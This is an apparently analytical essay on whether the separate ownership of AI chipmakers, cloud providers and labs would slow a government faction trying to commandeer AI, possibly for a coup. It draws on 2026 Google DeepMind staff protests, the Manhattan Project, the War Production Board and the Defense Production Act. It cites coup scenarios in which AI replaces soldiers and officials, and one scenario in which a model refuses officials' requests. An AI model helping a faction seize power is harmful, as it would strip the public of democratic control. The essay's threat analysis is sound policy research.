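On November 12 the unions asked a British government committee to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot that would bind the company. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), relaying WIRED, says that about 1,000 employees would qualify, while Steinhorn gives 1,200. The organizers want staff to be able to decline projects on ethical grounds. Google maintains that a union may bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, so even after a successful ballot the unions might be unable to bargain over military work.

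Several differences may explain why Google staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers and that Google had closed the internal social network and many of the mailing lists where they used to organize. Google never announced the deal internally, and some staff did not know about it. In 2026 Google could also point to OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, which had all accepted similar terms.

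Turner thought even a large group of senior employees would be fragile. Google could offer each of them a $15 million bonus to stay, a few would accept, and the others would lose heart because none could be sure who was still committed. He therefore built his plan around one person, Dean, whose departure he thought might leave Gemini in shambles. Turner concludes from the terms Google signed that Dean probably never threatened to leave.

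Almost all of this happened at Google, which is active in every layer of the supply chain. Its employees protested and resigned even though these layers were not separately owned, so their record is evidence about staff but little evidence about the effect of separate ownership. It may also understate how people would react to a coup. Most of these employees were objecting to a contract that their employer considered lawful, and more of them might refuse a plainly illegal order, though a faction would have strong reason to make its orders look routine.

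### When AI does the engineering

Liguori told Steinhorn that AI companies could not withstand a strike, because their models need continuous maintenance. This argument is weaker now that AI systems write most of the code at the leading labs. A lab could probably keep an existing model running through a walkout that would have crippled it a few years ago, though none has had to try. Some DeepMind employees therefore want a union soon, before managers decide that they can do without researchers too.

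Researchers may be able to refuse for longer than other staff. In jhallard's rough sequence, AI replaces support and finance staff first and software engineers next, and nobody knows whether it can replace the researchers whose judgment keeps a lab at the frontier. Perhaps 50 of them will prove irreplaceable and keep their power to refuse indefinitely. If not, a lab that once depended on 200 researchers might come to depend on 15 executives, and governments have long experience of pressuring executives. A government could wait for that to happen and then take control without wrecking the lab.

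Human workers are also easier to replace because new ones keep arriving. An unnamed DeepMind employee told the BBC that many people who had joined for its original mission could leave, but that a "pipeline" of people early in their careers could take their jobs. Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) reproduces the remarks.

In some of the coup scenarios that Davidson and colleagues describe, AI replaces soldiers and officials as well. If that happened, a leader would no longer have to fear that people would refuse an illegal order, and strikes might stop working. That would take far more capable AI than the kind that writes most of a lab's code.

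AI labor could also create new opportunities to refuse. In jhallard's scenario, officials obtain Anthropic's latest model after an earlier dispute over contract terms, but the model refuses some of their requests and they have to go back to the lab for a different version. A company that relies on another company's AI for engineering work can also lose access to it overnight. Staff at xAI were reportedly using Claude to write software until Anthropic cut them off. Separate ownership would help in such cases, because a lab that refused to join a coalition could also withhold its AI from the companies that did. But the leading labs have their own coding models, so a coalition that included one of them could use that lab's model instead.

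### How long a refusal has to last

A refusal delays a government only while officials have no substitute, and it stops them only if the delay outlasts the emergency. Officials had substitutes for those who refused in 2026. The Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic was February 27, and OpenAI announced its deal the same day. Turner accepts that if Google had also refused, xAI would still have supplied its models.

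Substitutes are scarcer for the most advanced chips, so a chipmaker's refusal might be harder to get around. But it would affect only chips not yet delivered. New orders take months or years to fill, while jhallard thinks officials could turn an existing data center over to another lab in weeks. A coalition in a hurry would therefore try to take over an existing data center instead of waiting for new chips.

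Google signed about two months after the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic, and staff were responsible for only part of that delay. Two months would matter little in a war that lasted for years, but it could ruin a faction that had ten weeks before an election it expected to lose, if every other usable supplier also held out. However, officials who expect refusals can arrange suppliers in advance. By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

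## How the Manhattan Project directed privately owned contractors

Between 1942 and 1945, the US Army's Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb through private companies and universities that kept their own owners, boards and staff. It is probably the strongest American precedent for the claim that a coordinating office can do the job of a common owner. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 1999), a short Department of Energy history, puts the cost at about $2.2 billion. At its peak in 1944, the project employed roughly 130,000 people. President Roosevelt approved full-scale construction in December 1942, and the United States dropped the first bomb on Hiroshima in August 1945.

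A bomb needed a small amount of either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is very hard to separate because it is chemically identical to the rest. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors, and chemists then have to extract it from highly radioactive uranium. In 1942 nobody knew which process would work on an industrial scale, so the Army paid for several at once and assigned them to different companies.

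### One officer who could decide

The Army's coordinating office achieved little until one person in it could decide for everybody. The Army took over construction in June 1942, but the colonel in charge put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately, and nobody had the job of settling such disputes. The confusion also made it harder to get scarce materials. On September 17 the Army gave the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer officer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had acted to obtain the site and secured a better priority for materials. A committee with one member each from the Army, the Navy and the government's wartime science office supervised him.

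The War Production Board determined whose orders industry filled first, and its head, Donald Nelson, did not want to give the Manhattan Project the top rating, AAA. According to an account from Y-12, one of the plants the project built, Groves wrote the letter for Nelson's signature himself and threatened to go to President Roosevelt, and Nelson signed. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped oversee the project, considered the rating one of its turning points, according to the Nuclear Museum's *James B. Conant's Interview*.

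Groves's staff used the top rating, AAA, sparingly. They kept the project's ordinary rating at the same level as other war construction, since a higher one would have attracted attention, and raised individual items to AAA when they would otherwise have arrived too late. The War Production Board normally wanted detailed reasons for each AAA rating. The project could not give them without revealing secrets, so its own liaison officer in Washington approved the ratings and reported them within 24 hours. In its internal history, the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organization that ran the project, called this delegation of authority the only one of its kind.

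In early 1943 the project urgently needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 percent of the company's orders already had a higher rating than the project's ordinary one. An AAA rating put the equipment ahead of them. By March 1946 the liaison office had issued AAA ratings for more than $77 million of goods, only about 3.5 percent of what the project spent. But over five months in 1944 and 1945 the project accounted for 41 percent of the value of all AAA ratings, more than the rest of the Army.

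When priority ratings could not solve a shortage, the project's staff also bargained with other agencies. Y-12's magnets needed more copper than the country could spare from making shells, so the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind the coils. In 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory needed seventy machine tools, which manufacturers said would take four to six months to deliver. The liaison office learned that an aircraft plant on Long Island was losing its contracts. It stationed an officer there to stop anyone else from removing the plant's tools, and had Army trucks waiting to take them west.

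### Government plants run by private companies

Most of the production work followed a model now called government-owned, contractor-operated. The government paid for and owned the land, buildings and machinery, while a company supplied the managers and engineers and hired the workers. Documents posted online by ICAAD, a human rights organization, describe the Army operating its main sites this way through contracts with the University of California, DuPont and Union Carbide.

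| Site | Task | Who did the work |
|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 with magnets | The University of California's Berkeley laboratory developed the process, Stone & Webster built the plant and Tennessee Eastman operated it |
| K-25, Tennessee | Separating uranium-235 by passing uranium gas through fine barriers | Kellex, a company set up for the purpose, designed the plant and Union Carbide operated it |
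| X-10, Tennessee | Testing plutonium production | DuPont built the plant and the University of Chicago operated it |
| Hanford, Washington | Producing plutonium in quantity | DuPont designed, built and operated the plant, with research from Chicago |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Designing and building the bombs | The University of California supplied staff and materials under contract |

The Army divided the work among companies partly out of necessity. It had first chosen Stone & Webster as the overall engineering and construction company. By October 1942 it was clear that the parts of the project were too far apart and too complicated for one company, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account. Groves then took plutonium production away from Stone & Webster and offered it to DuPont. He added more separately owned companies because he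 needed their expertise.

Groves's office coordinated the contractors by setting their deadlines and deciding what each plant would supply to the others. In January 1943 Groves stunned the Y-12 contractors, who had not yet settled the design of the tanks, by telling them to have the first unit of 96 running by July and 500 delivered by the end of the year. That summer, because nobody could make a good enough barrier for K-25, the project's leaders reduced that plant's role to producing partly enriched uranium for Y-12 to finish, and Groves doubled the size of Y-12. A year later he learned of a Navy experiment with a third process and gave another contractor, H. K. Ferguson, 90 days to build a plant more than twenty times as large and get it running, so that it could also supply Y-12.

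Groves could direct these businesses almost as fully as a common owner could have. He changed the purpose of Union Carbide's plant, and therefore the material Tennessee Eastman's plant had to process, without either company buying a share in the other. His authority could not prevent technical failures, however. The first Y-12 unit failed in its trials, and Groves shut it down in December 1943 and sent the magnet coils back to the manufacturer. The first four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late.

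### DuPont's terms

Groves began trying to recruit DuPont, then one of the country's largest chemical companies, soon after he took over. Its managers had good reasons to hesitate. Nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction when he first approached them, and they thought mass production of plutonium by 1945 was possible but unlikely. An accident might devastate the area around the plant. DuPont also had as much war work as it could comfortably handle, and it still resented accusations that it had profiteered in the First World War. The *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*, an agreement between the company and the government, records that DuPont had been extremely reluctant.

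Groves appealed to patriotism and to the war. In his memoir, excerpted on the blog Isegoria, he says he told DuPont that Germany and its allies might soon be able to make the same materials, that the only defense against a weapon made from them was the fear of retaliation, and that an American bomb, if it came in time, would shorten the war and prevent tens of thousands of American casualties. Groves believed that the last argument had persuaded Walter Carpenter, DuPont's president, and his colleagues. In their own recollections, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, they gave more weight to Roosevelt. Crawford Greenewalt, an engineer who later became DuPont's president, said that with Roosevelt's assurance "it became a question of patriotic duty to do it, so we did."

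DuPont's contract was cost-plus-fixed-fee, meaning the government reimbursed the company's costs and added a set sum as profit. DuPont insisted on making no profit, so the fee was one dollar. The government also paid allowances for overheads, and DuPont had to return any unspent money. Because nobody could predict the hazards, the company asked for the greatest possible protection against losses. It also gave up any patent rights from the work. The government paid the dollar soon after the war, but its auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. Groves tells this story in a passage that appears in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*.

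DuPont gained authority over the work, which was more valuable than a fee. It demanded full charge of the plutonium project in Tennessee, and Groves welcomed this. Groves had also put three DuPont people on the four-man committee that reviewed the competing processes before Roosevelt's decision. The physicists at Chicago complained that their laboratory was becoming little more than a subsidiary of DuPont. They still had to answer the company's questions and check its designs, because DuPont knew little nuclear physics, despite its experience building factories. DuPont lent Chicago experienced engineers and trained some of them there for Hanford. Much of the coordination between separate organizations happened through staff loans like these rather than through contracts.

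### How much was compulsion

Gosling writes that DuPont's managers "resisted but did not refuse", and nothing in these accounts suggests that anyone ordered the company to build Hanford. It held out for roughly ten weeks, from Groves's first approaches in September until he told it to begin design and construction on December 1. During that time it set conditions, and he accepted them. DuPont consented, but it was under heavy pressure because the country was at war, the president wanted the plant, and the government had wide powers over industry that it could have used. A company with DuPont's reputation would also have had trouble explaining a refusal after the war.

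DuPont's conduct after the war is the clearest evidence that it had a choice. It had promised to stay out of the bomb business once the war ended, and it left Hanford to General Electric. When the government wanted a plant for the hydrogen bomb in 1950, it had to ask DuPont again. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported that DuPont agreed on the same terms, for another dollar.

Other people had much less choice. About 1,500 people living around Hanford learned in early 1943 that the government had acquired their land under its war powers, according to the National Park Service's *About Hanford*. Landowners received small settlements and had 30 to 90 days to leave, and the Army barred local tribes from the area. Many owners went to court over the price, and the Army settled with them to save time. Manufacturers also had to accept orders with priority ratings.

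The government used compulsion mostly for land and equipment, and persuasion for the companies whose judgment it needed. It could check whether General Electric had delivered its equipment, but it would have had much more trouble telling whether DuPont's best engineers were really trying to solve a new problem. The argument that a frontier AI lab is hard to commandeer depends on the same difference between checking deliveries and checking effort.

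### Secrecy and patents

The Manhattan Project is strong evidence against relying on separate ownership to make government control harder to hide. Its patent office was administering 2,424 contracts and subcontracts by the end of 1946, yet many workers learned what they had been making only when they heard about Hiroshima on the radio.

Groves did this by dividing up information. He wrote in his memoir that he wanted each person to understand his own part of the work thoroughly and nothing more, a rule quoted in the Isegoria blog post *We made certain that each member of the project thoroughly understood his* (2025). An engineer at one plant usually had no reason to know what another plant did with its product. A manufacturer whose other orders were delayed could see that something had priority over them, but so did many other things in wartime. Even the War Production Board gave the project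 its highest priority rating without knowing the details.

Secrecy also let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime political considerations, which Gosling considers its "one overwhelming advantage." Money would be available as long as the White House supported him. This freedom helped the Army build a bomb quickly, but a faction inside a government would value it for much worse reasons.

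Patents gave the government control that would outlast the contracts. In the summer of 1942 Roosevelt directed that the government control the project through patents as far as possible, because the owner of a patented invention can decide who uses it. The wartime science office had often let companies own their inventions and license them to the government. Its lawyers renegotiated those contracts so that a government official decided who owned each invention, retroactive to the date of signing. The Manhattan District (1946) recorded 5,600 inventions by the end of that year.

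Officials set different patent terms for different companies. A company that supplied only its standard products did not have to hand over its patents. One that contributed its own expertise could usually keep a license to use its inventions outside atomic energy. General Electric negotiated to keep title to inventions that were not important to the project, while DuPont wanted no patent rights from Hanford and refused responsibility for reporting inventions. The government gave up little through these concessions, because it still controlled everything needed to make a bomb.

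### The monopoly after the war

The government gave up most of its wartime control over industry soon after victory. The War Production Board closed in November 1945, and the project's own priorities office closed within a few months. But the government tightened its control over atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and gave it ownership of the materials that could fuel a bomb and of nearly all the plants that produced them. The act also abolished private patents on atomic weapons. The commission took over from the Army at the end of that year.

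Private companies continued to run the plants, but they could not start nuclear businesses of their own. Congress could impose this ban with little resistance from industry partly because the government already owned Hanford, Oak Ridge and most of the important patents, which left little to take from private owners. According to the government historian Alice Buck, only the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made a nuclear industry possible. By then, the wartime emergency arrangement had kept private owners out for more than a decade.

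### How far the comparison with AI holds

The government was the only customer for plutonium in 1943, so DuPont's work at Hanford took no supply away from anyone else. DuPont could build the plant for a fee of one dollar because its other businesses kept earning money. AI labs, by contrast, sell their models to a very large market and have promised much of the revenue to their suppliers. The whole Manhattan Project cost roughly $40 billion in today's money, less than Anthropic's commitments for a single year. A government that covered all of a lab's costs and protected it against losses, as the US did for DuPont, would take on a larger bill than the Manhattan Project's. It could pay much less for a smaller share of the lab's work, but the lab would still have obligations to other customers.

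Secrecy would also be harder than it was for the Manhattan Project, at least for anything that disrupted the AI companies' customers. Nuclear scientists had begun to withhold their results before the Army was involved. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most of them not to publish on sensitive subjects, especially uranium fission, according to a history on the Federation of American Scientists' website. AI, by contrast, is now used by more than a billion people, and businesses would quickly notice if a model they depended on disappeared or slowed down. But a government could leave the public products alone and run a secret project beside them, on separate machines with a small cleared staff. The Manhattan Project's contractors did much the same, continuing their ordinary business while part of the company worked on the bomb.

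Groves built new plants on government land, so he never had to take a factory from its shareholders, and the government kept the Hanford plant when DuPont left. Today's AI data centers, by contrast, mostly belong to private companies or their landlords. A government could copy the wartime model by building its own data centers and hiring a lab to run them. Most of the Department of Energy's national laboratories still operate under that kind of contract. But the government would need chips from the same production lines that supply Amazon, Google and Microsoft, much as Groves needed equipment from General Electric when it was already full of other orders. Putting the government's order first would leave the cloud companies with fewer new chips, even if the government took over none of their existing data centers.

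Taking over existing data centers would raise harder legal questions than the Manhattan Project faced, but would be much faster. Hanford's site was mostly sheep pasture and farmland when the Army arrived in early 1943, and the project needed about two and a half years to turn laboratory research into a bomb, whereas today's AI models already work.

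## How the War Production Board directed industries it did not own

The War Production Board set priorities among the many customers in the wartime economy, including the Manhattan Project. Groves dealt with a small number of large contractors, while the Board had to steer tens of thousands of companies with a staff that never exceeded 22,847. The Board is therefore a harder test than the Manhattan Project of whether a coordinating office can do the job of a common owner.

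President Roosevelt created the War Production Board in January 1942, a month after Pearl Harbor. He had first tried several weaker agencies and resisted putting one person in charge, saying there was no need for a "Poobah, Czar, or Akoond of Swat" (Landon-Lane and Rockoff, 1996, *The Paradox of Planning*). This time he put Donald Nelson, a purchasing executive from the retailer Sears, in charge and let Nelson draft his own powers. Roosevelt signed the draft as an executive order, according to American Heritage's *American Superweapon*.

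### Powers over other people's contracts

Most of the Board's authority came from statutes. In March 1942 Congress passed the Second War Powers Act, which allowed the president to put defense orders ahead of private ones and to make companies accept them. If defense needs would cause a shortage, the president could also allocate materials and facilities "upon such conditions and to such extent as he shall deem necessary". Roosevelt delegated these powers to the Board. Congress granted very similar powers in the Defense Production Act of 1950.

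Officials could inspect a company's books and premises, and anyone who willfully broke the rules risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The act also protected manufacturers that broke private contracts to comply with a government order. They owed their customers no damages, even if a court later found the order invalid, which removed one of the better reasons for suppliers to resist. With the same protection, a cloud provider could take promised capacity away from a lab under a government order without worrying about a lawsuit from the lab.

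Separate laws allowed the government to requisition equipment and materials if it needed them immediately and could not get them on fair terms. The Board considered this a drastic measure. It made only 7 requisitions in 1944 and approved 46 by other agencies, according to the War Production Board's *War Production in 1944* (1945). Some owners of scarce goods, including crawler tractors and rubber thread, agreed to sell after negotiations, knowing that the government could otherwise requisition the goods.

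### Stopping civilian production

The Board freed up factories by issuing limitation orders, which restricted or banned the goods they had been making. The first order cut back car production, and civilian car production stopped altogether in February 1942. This saved steel and rubber and left some of the country's best factories idle, which gave the car companies a strong reason to accept contracts for tanks, trucks and aircraft parts.

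Other orders halted production of refrigerators, washing machines and typewriters for civilians, or banned the use of scarce metals in common household goods. In 1944 alone the Board issued about 2,700 orders, regulations and amendments. Companies and individuals filed about 142,000 appeals that year, almost half of them about telephones. The Board's industry divisions granted or recommended relief in nearly half of all cases, so the controls were less rigid in practice than as written.

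The same method could work on an AI lab. Officials who wanted a lab's help might cap the compute it could use for commercial products and then offer it a government contract for the idle capacity, so they would not have to order it to build anything.

### Why priority ratings failed

The Board inherited the system of preference ratings that Groves would later use to get his equipment first. The original scale had three letters, each divided into ten numbered bands, with A-1 at the top. Officials could be blamed if a contract they had rated lower was late, so they tended to give everything an A-1. Prime contractors, the companies that dealt directly with the government, could pass ratings on to their suppliers, and they also tended to use A-1 for everything.

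Priority ratings became less useful as more orders received the top rating, a problem called priorities inflation. A steel mill with 100 tons to sell and A-1 orders for 150 tons could not tell from the ratings which buyers should go without. In November 1941 officials split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and they later added higher ratings, up to AAA. Each new top grade helped only until too many orders had it. Manufacturers had to fill equally rated orders in the order they arrived. *Full Tide of War*, part of the Bureau of the Budget's 1946 history of wartime government, describes how the Navy could therefore get electrical equipment for ships that were a year from launching while the Army waited for something urgent.

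The ratings were failing partly because the government had ordered more than the country could make. In January 1942 the armed services and other agencies wanted about $60 billion of war production for the year, while the Board's staff thought $40 billion was feasible. Industry beat the staff's estimate by about 10 percent but still fell far short of what the agencies wanted. Some shipyards were holding steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy badly needed escort vessels against submarines. During the summer and fall of 1942, scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, shut down briefly because they had run out of materials.

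The government's own purchasing officers, rather than uncooperative companies, had caused this by bidding against one another, each convinced that their own program was the most urgent. In October the Board's planning committee reported that the programs for 1943, which totaled $115 billion, were impossible. With Roosevelt's backing, Nelson then asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff to revise them. No system of controls could have worked without the resulting cuts, because orders would still have exceeded the available metal.

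### Rationing three metals

The Board first tried to replace ratings with a plan that covered every large war plant individually. About 10,000 contractors had to report their orders and stocks, and the Board decided how much of each scarce material each could buy. Large manufacturers and the Army attacked this as unworkable, and the Board didn't have the staff to run it well. Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board from the Army-Navy Munitions Board, announced a simpler replacement, the Controlled Materials Plan, in November 1942. It took full effect in July 1943.

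The new Controlled Materials Plan rationed only steel, copper and aluminum, because controlling those three metals was enough to limit production of almost everything else a war needed. Every quarter, the Board divided the expected supply among claimant agencies such as the War Department, the Navy and the office for civilian supply. There were seven agencies at first and thirteen by 1944. Each agency divided its share among its prime contractors, which passed part of what they received to their suppliers.

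Warship construction shows how this worked. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Raw Materials Distribution* uses the example of ships the New York Shipbuilding Corporation built for the Navy, with turbines from General Electric. It also names Bethlehem among the steel producers. The tonnages here are invented, but the steps follow the War Production Board's *Controlled Materials Plan* (1942) and Landon-Lane and Rockoff's description.

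1. New York Shipbuilding works out how much steel each ship will take, including scrap, and asks General Electric for the same figures for the turbines. The Navy adds up such lists from all its contractors and requests 1 million tons of carbon steel for the quarter.
2. The Board's Requirements Committee, on which every claimant agency has a seat, compares the requests with the expected supply. In one quarter the agencies received about 86 percent of the carbon steel they had requested. At that rate the Navy gets 860,000 tons and has to delay some of its ships.
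3. The Navy allots 20,000 tons to New York Shipbuilding and gives it an allotment number, which works like a ration ticket.
4. New York Shipbuilding uses 18,500 tons of this for the steel it buys itself. It passes the other 1,500 tons to General Electric along with its order for turbines.
5. General Electric puts the allotment number on its order to Bethlehem, which fills the order and reports the shipment to the Board.

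The Board could therefore direct steel to a turbine without owning any of the companies involved or knowing how to build a turbine. It decided how much steel the Navy would get and left the detailed decisions to the people who knew the work. Makers of standard parts, such as electric motors, often had too many customers to fit into this chain, so the Board allotted materials to them directly.

Parts soon became scarcer than metal. In February 1943 the Board began to approve delivery schedules for critical components such as valves and motors. For the scarcest components, a buyer needed the Board's permission to place an order, and the Board could choose which plant would fill it. The Board could also move orders from an overloaded manufacturer to a competitor with spare capacity, much as a common owner shifts work between its own factories.

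Advanced chips would be the obvious thing to ration in AI, and they have far fewer suppliers to supervise than valves did. But a cloud provider can assign the same chip to a different customer every day for years, whereas steel could not be reassigned once it was built into a ship. Rationing only new chips would leave companies free to use the ones they already had, so the rationing office would also have to allocate existing data centers. The 1942 act's reference to "facilities" offers a precedent for this.

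### How much the plan explains

Many historians have credited the Controlled Materials Plan with rescuing American war production. The best known of them, Eliot Janeway, wrote in 1951 that it "flooded the fighting fronts with firepower". Paul Koistinen's 2004 history is more moderate, treating the plan as one important part of a larger system.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the plan came too late to deserve the credit. Janeway relied on annual figures, which show munitions output nearly doubling between 1942 and 1943. The monthly figures show that output had already reached 86 percent of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Copper production had peaked in June. Agencies also didn't hand out all the metal they received. In one quarter they passed only 93 percent of their carbon steel on to contractors. If steel had still been desperately short, they would presumably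 have found a use for the rest.

They suggest that munitions deliveries were delayed mostly by the time it took to build factories, and that the market did much of the coordinating. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849, when people went west because they expected to get rich, without anyone ordering them to.

The timing is strong evidence against Janeway's account. It is weaker evidence against government direction in general, because limitation orders and ratings were in force for most of the time output was rising fastest, and the government was the customer paying for it. The Board's success may have owed more to government purchases than to its orders. A government that wanted to direct AI companies might likewise get further by spending heavily than by issuing orders.

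### Executives on loan and government factories

Businesspeople ran much of the Board. At the start of 1944, 796 of its executives were on loan from their companies and worked for the government for nothing or a dollar a year. They still drew their company salaries, Time reported. A Senate committee under Harry Truman criticized the arrangement, and Nelson told the senators that they were scaring away people he needed, according to a news photograph caption in the Truman Library's *Donald M. Nelson and Senator Harry S. Truman*. Charles E. Wilson, president of General Electric, came to Washington to take charge of production scheduling and by 1943 was the Board's second-in-command.

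This arrangement was clearly a state-linked coalition, and it was lawful. Officials supplied the legal authority, and people from the regulated industries supplied much of the knowledge. A company has less reason to resist an order if people from its own industry helped write it. The Board also consulted 1,009 industry advisory committees during 1944.

Competitors who met to discuss output and customers could easily have broken antitrust law. The Attorney General allowed industry committees to advise but not to make decisions. Oil industry committees had more freedom, and helped plan and carry out government programs under an agreement with the Justice Department. Under a law of June 1942, the Board's chairman could also protect companies from antitrust prosecution by certifying that their joint action was necessary for the war. Antitrust law helps keep separately owned companies from acting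 as one, and the government could suspend it when it wanted them to act together.

The government offered manufacturers generous terms. It paid almost 90 percent of the cost of expanding and converting factories to make aircraft, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, an official history. Much of this kind of investment went through the Defense Plant Corporation, a government company that built factories, kept the title and leased them to manufacturers. This let manufacturers expand without risking their own money on plants they might not need in peacetime. Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts like DuPont's also protected manufacturers against losses, although Congress limited the fee to 7 percent of the estimated cost.

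The Smaller War Plants Corporation, an agency set up to help small manufacturers, found after the war that 100 corporations had received about two-thirds of the value of prime contracts between 1940 and 1944. In 1944 the agency helped small companies win $2.1 billion of prime contracts, while the country produced $61.3 billion of munitions. This concentration made the government's job easier because it could reach much of the economy through a hundred head offices, which then dealt with thousands of subcontractors. The AI industry is already concentrated in far fewer companies.

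### Punishing refusal

When a company broke its rules, the Board could issue a suspension order, which withheld scarce materials for a limited time. It could also prosecute serious offenders or ask a court for an injunction. The company could have a hearing before a suspension order and appeal afterwards. In December 1944 Congress also gave companies five days to challenge an order in court before it took effect.

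Officials soon used this power for other purposes, including to move workers into war plants. In late 1944 they wanted to limit how many people less essential businesses could employ, but the War Manpower Commission had no legal authority to enforce such limits on industry in general. The Board therefore issued a regulation that let it take away the priorities and allocations of companies that refused, if a hearing found that they were wasting scarce materials. The White House official who requested the regulation said that he would not ask for voluntary cooperation without a way to deal with the few who withheld it.

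Congress gave officials control over metal, and they used it to enforce a labor policy that the responsible agency had no power to enforce itself. This may be the most worrying precedent in the Board's history, because officials who controlled the supply of chips could put similar pressure on a lab over its hiring, its safety rules or the answers its models give.

### Wartime seizures and Montgomery Ward

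Roosevelt ordered dozens of seizures of war-related businesses during labor unrest, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The Smith–Connally Act of June 1943 gave the president explicit authority to take over war plants. In August 1944, the Navy took over five West Coast plants where workers were on strike. The government usually seized businesses to end a labor dispute so that production could continue. These cases therefore provide little evidence about owners who refused to produce what the government wanted.

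Montgomery Ward is the best-known case of an owner who resisted. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, the company handled two-fifths of the country's mail-order business and had obtained tens of thousands of priority ratings by presenting itself as essential to the war. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, objected to a union agreement devised by the National War Labor Board, the agency that settled wartime labor disputes. He accepted it under protest in 1942, only after Roosevelt personally ordered it.

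In April 1944, Roosevelt ordered the Commerce Department to run the company, and Avery shouted "To hell with the government!" at the Attorney General, as the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018) describes. Soldiers then carried Avery out of the office. But the company kept resisting, and in December Roosevelt sent the War Department to seize its property in six states. Roosevelt accused Avery of "consistent and wilful defiance" of the Labor Board in a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project.

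The government seized Montgomery Ward from its chairman, Avery, twice, so private ownership was not much of a barrier once the president was willing to use soldiers. But the first seizure did not settle the dispute, and the government seized the company again eight months later. Avery defied officials even though the company depended on the Board for scarce goods, which shows that a stubborn owner could make control difficult. Clerks at a mail-order company could keep filling orders without the chairman, but officials who removed the head of an AI lab would also have to persuade its researchers to stay.

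### Rivals inside the government

The Board had more trouble with the armed services than with most companies. Early in 1942 Nelson let the Army and Navy place orders without the Board's approval, because the Board lacked the staff to review so many contracts. He thereby gave up what was probably the Board's best means of control, and he and Wilson spent much of the following year trying to get it back. Military leaders repeatedly proposed putting the Board under the Joint Chiefs of Staff or replacing Nelson with an officer. Roosevelt and Congress refused, with support from Truman's committee.

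In February 1943 Roosevelt decided to give Nelson's job to Bernard Baruch, who had run the equivalent agency in the First World War and had the military's support. By one account, Nelson found out a few hours before Roosevelt was to make the offer, immediately fired Eberstadt, whom the Army also favored, and told the press. Roosevelt kept Nelson because he did not want to side publicly with the military. Eberstadt was gone from the Board before the Controlled Materials Plan started.

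These rivalries slowed the Board down, but they also kept any one group from controlling the economy. The restraint came from an elected president, a Senate committee and agencies that had different aims. Separate ownership of the companies contributed little to it. A faction that already controlled the White House might face much less restraint, particularly if it had replaced the officials most likely to object.

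The government also needed nearly four years to build the mobilization agencies, from August 1939 to May 1943, according to *Industrial Mobilization*, a history of the wartime economy. An office for a few AI companies would be far smaller and could probably start work much sooner. But Nelson's Board had a declared war and a public that mostly wanted it to succeed. It told industry openly what it was doing, issuing 2,925 press releases in 1944 alone, and its own report gave more credit to the unity of the American people than to its legal powers. A faction trying to stay in office could offer AI companies the money, but it would have trouble winning that kind of consent.

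## What the Defense Production Act can compel from chipmakers, cloud providers and labs

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, early in the Korean War, and gave the president many of the powers the War Production Board had used. It is the most obvious law for directing a chipmaker, a cloud provider and a lab without buying them. Three of its seven original titles are still in force. Title I lets the president require companies to fill defense orders first and allocate scarce goods. Title III lets the president fund new production capacity. Title VII contains definitions, a power to collect information and rules that let competing companies cooperate.

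Congress let the other four titles expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. One of them had allowed the government to requisition property. Officials using the Act today therefore cannot seize an Amazon data center, though they may be able to decide whose work runs in it.

Officials can use the Act only for "national defense", which Congress has defined very broadly. The term covers military and energy production, homeland security, space, stockpiling and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Recent presidents have used the Act for vaccines, clean energy and minerals. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced up to $150 million for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production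 Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow complains that the Act has become "a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention". Since the definition already covers oil refining, an administration would have little trouble fitting AI into it.

### Priority, compelled acceptance and allocation

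In the official text on govinfo, the government's online document library, one long sentence of Title I contains three separate powers.

The president can require that defense contracts "take priority over performance under any other contract or order". If a lab didn't have enough compute for everyone, it would have to answer the government's requests first, with the same product it provides to other customers. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software and IT services, and its legality is well established (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

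The president can also make a company accept such a contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. He could therefore make a lab work for the Pentagon even if the lab had decided not to.

Finally, the president can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" in whatever way and on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. Chips are materials, and data centers and rented compute look very much like facilities and services.

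The sentence makes an exception for "contracts of employment", which matters a great deal for AI. Officials could order Anthropic to do a job, but they could not use this power to order a particular researcher to stay and do it. The staff who might slow down or leave after a government takeover could do the same after a Title I order.

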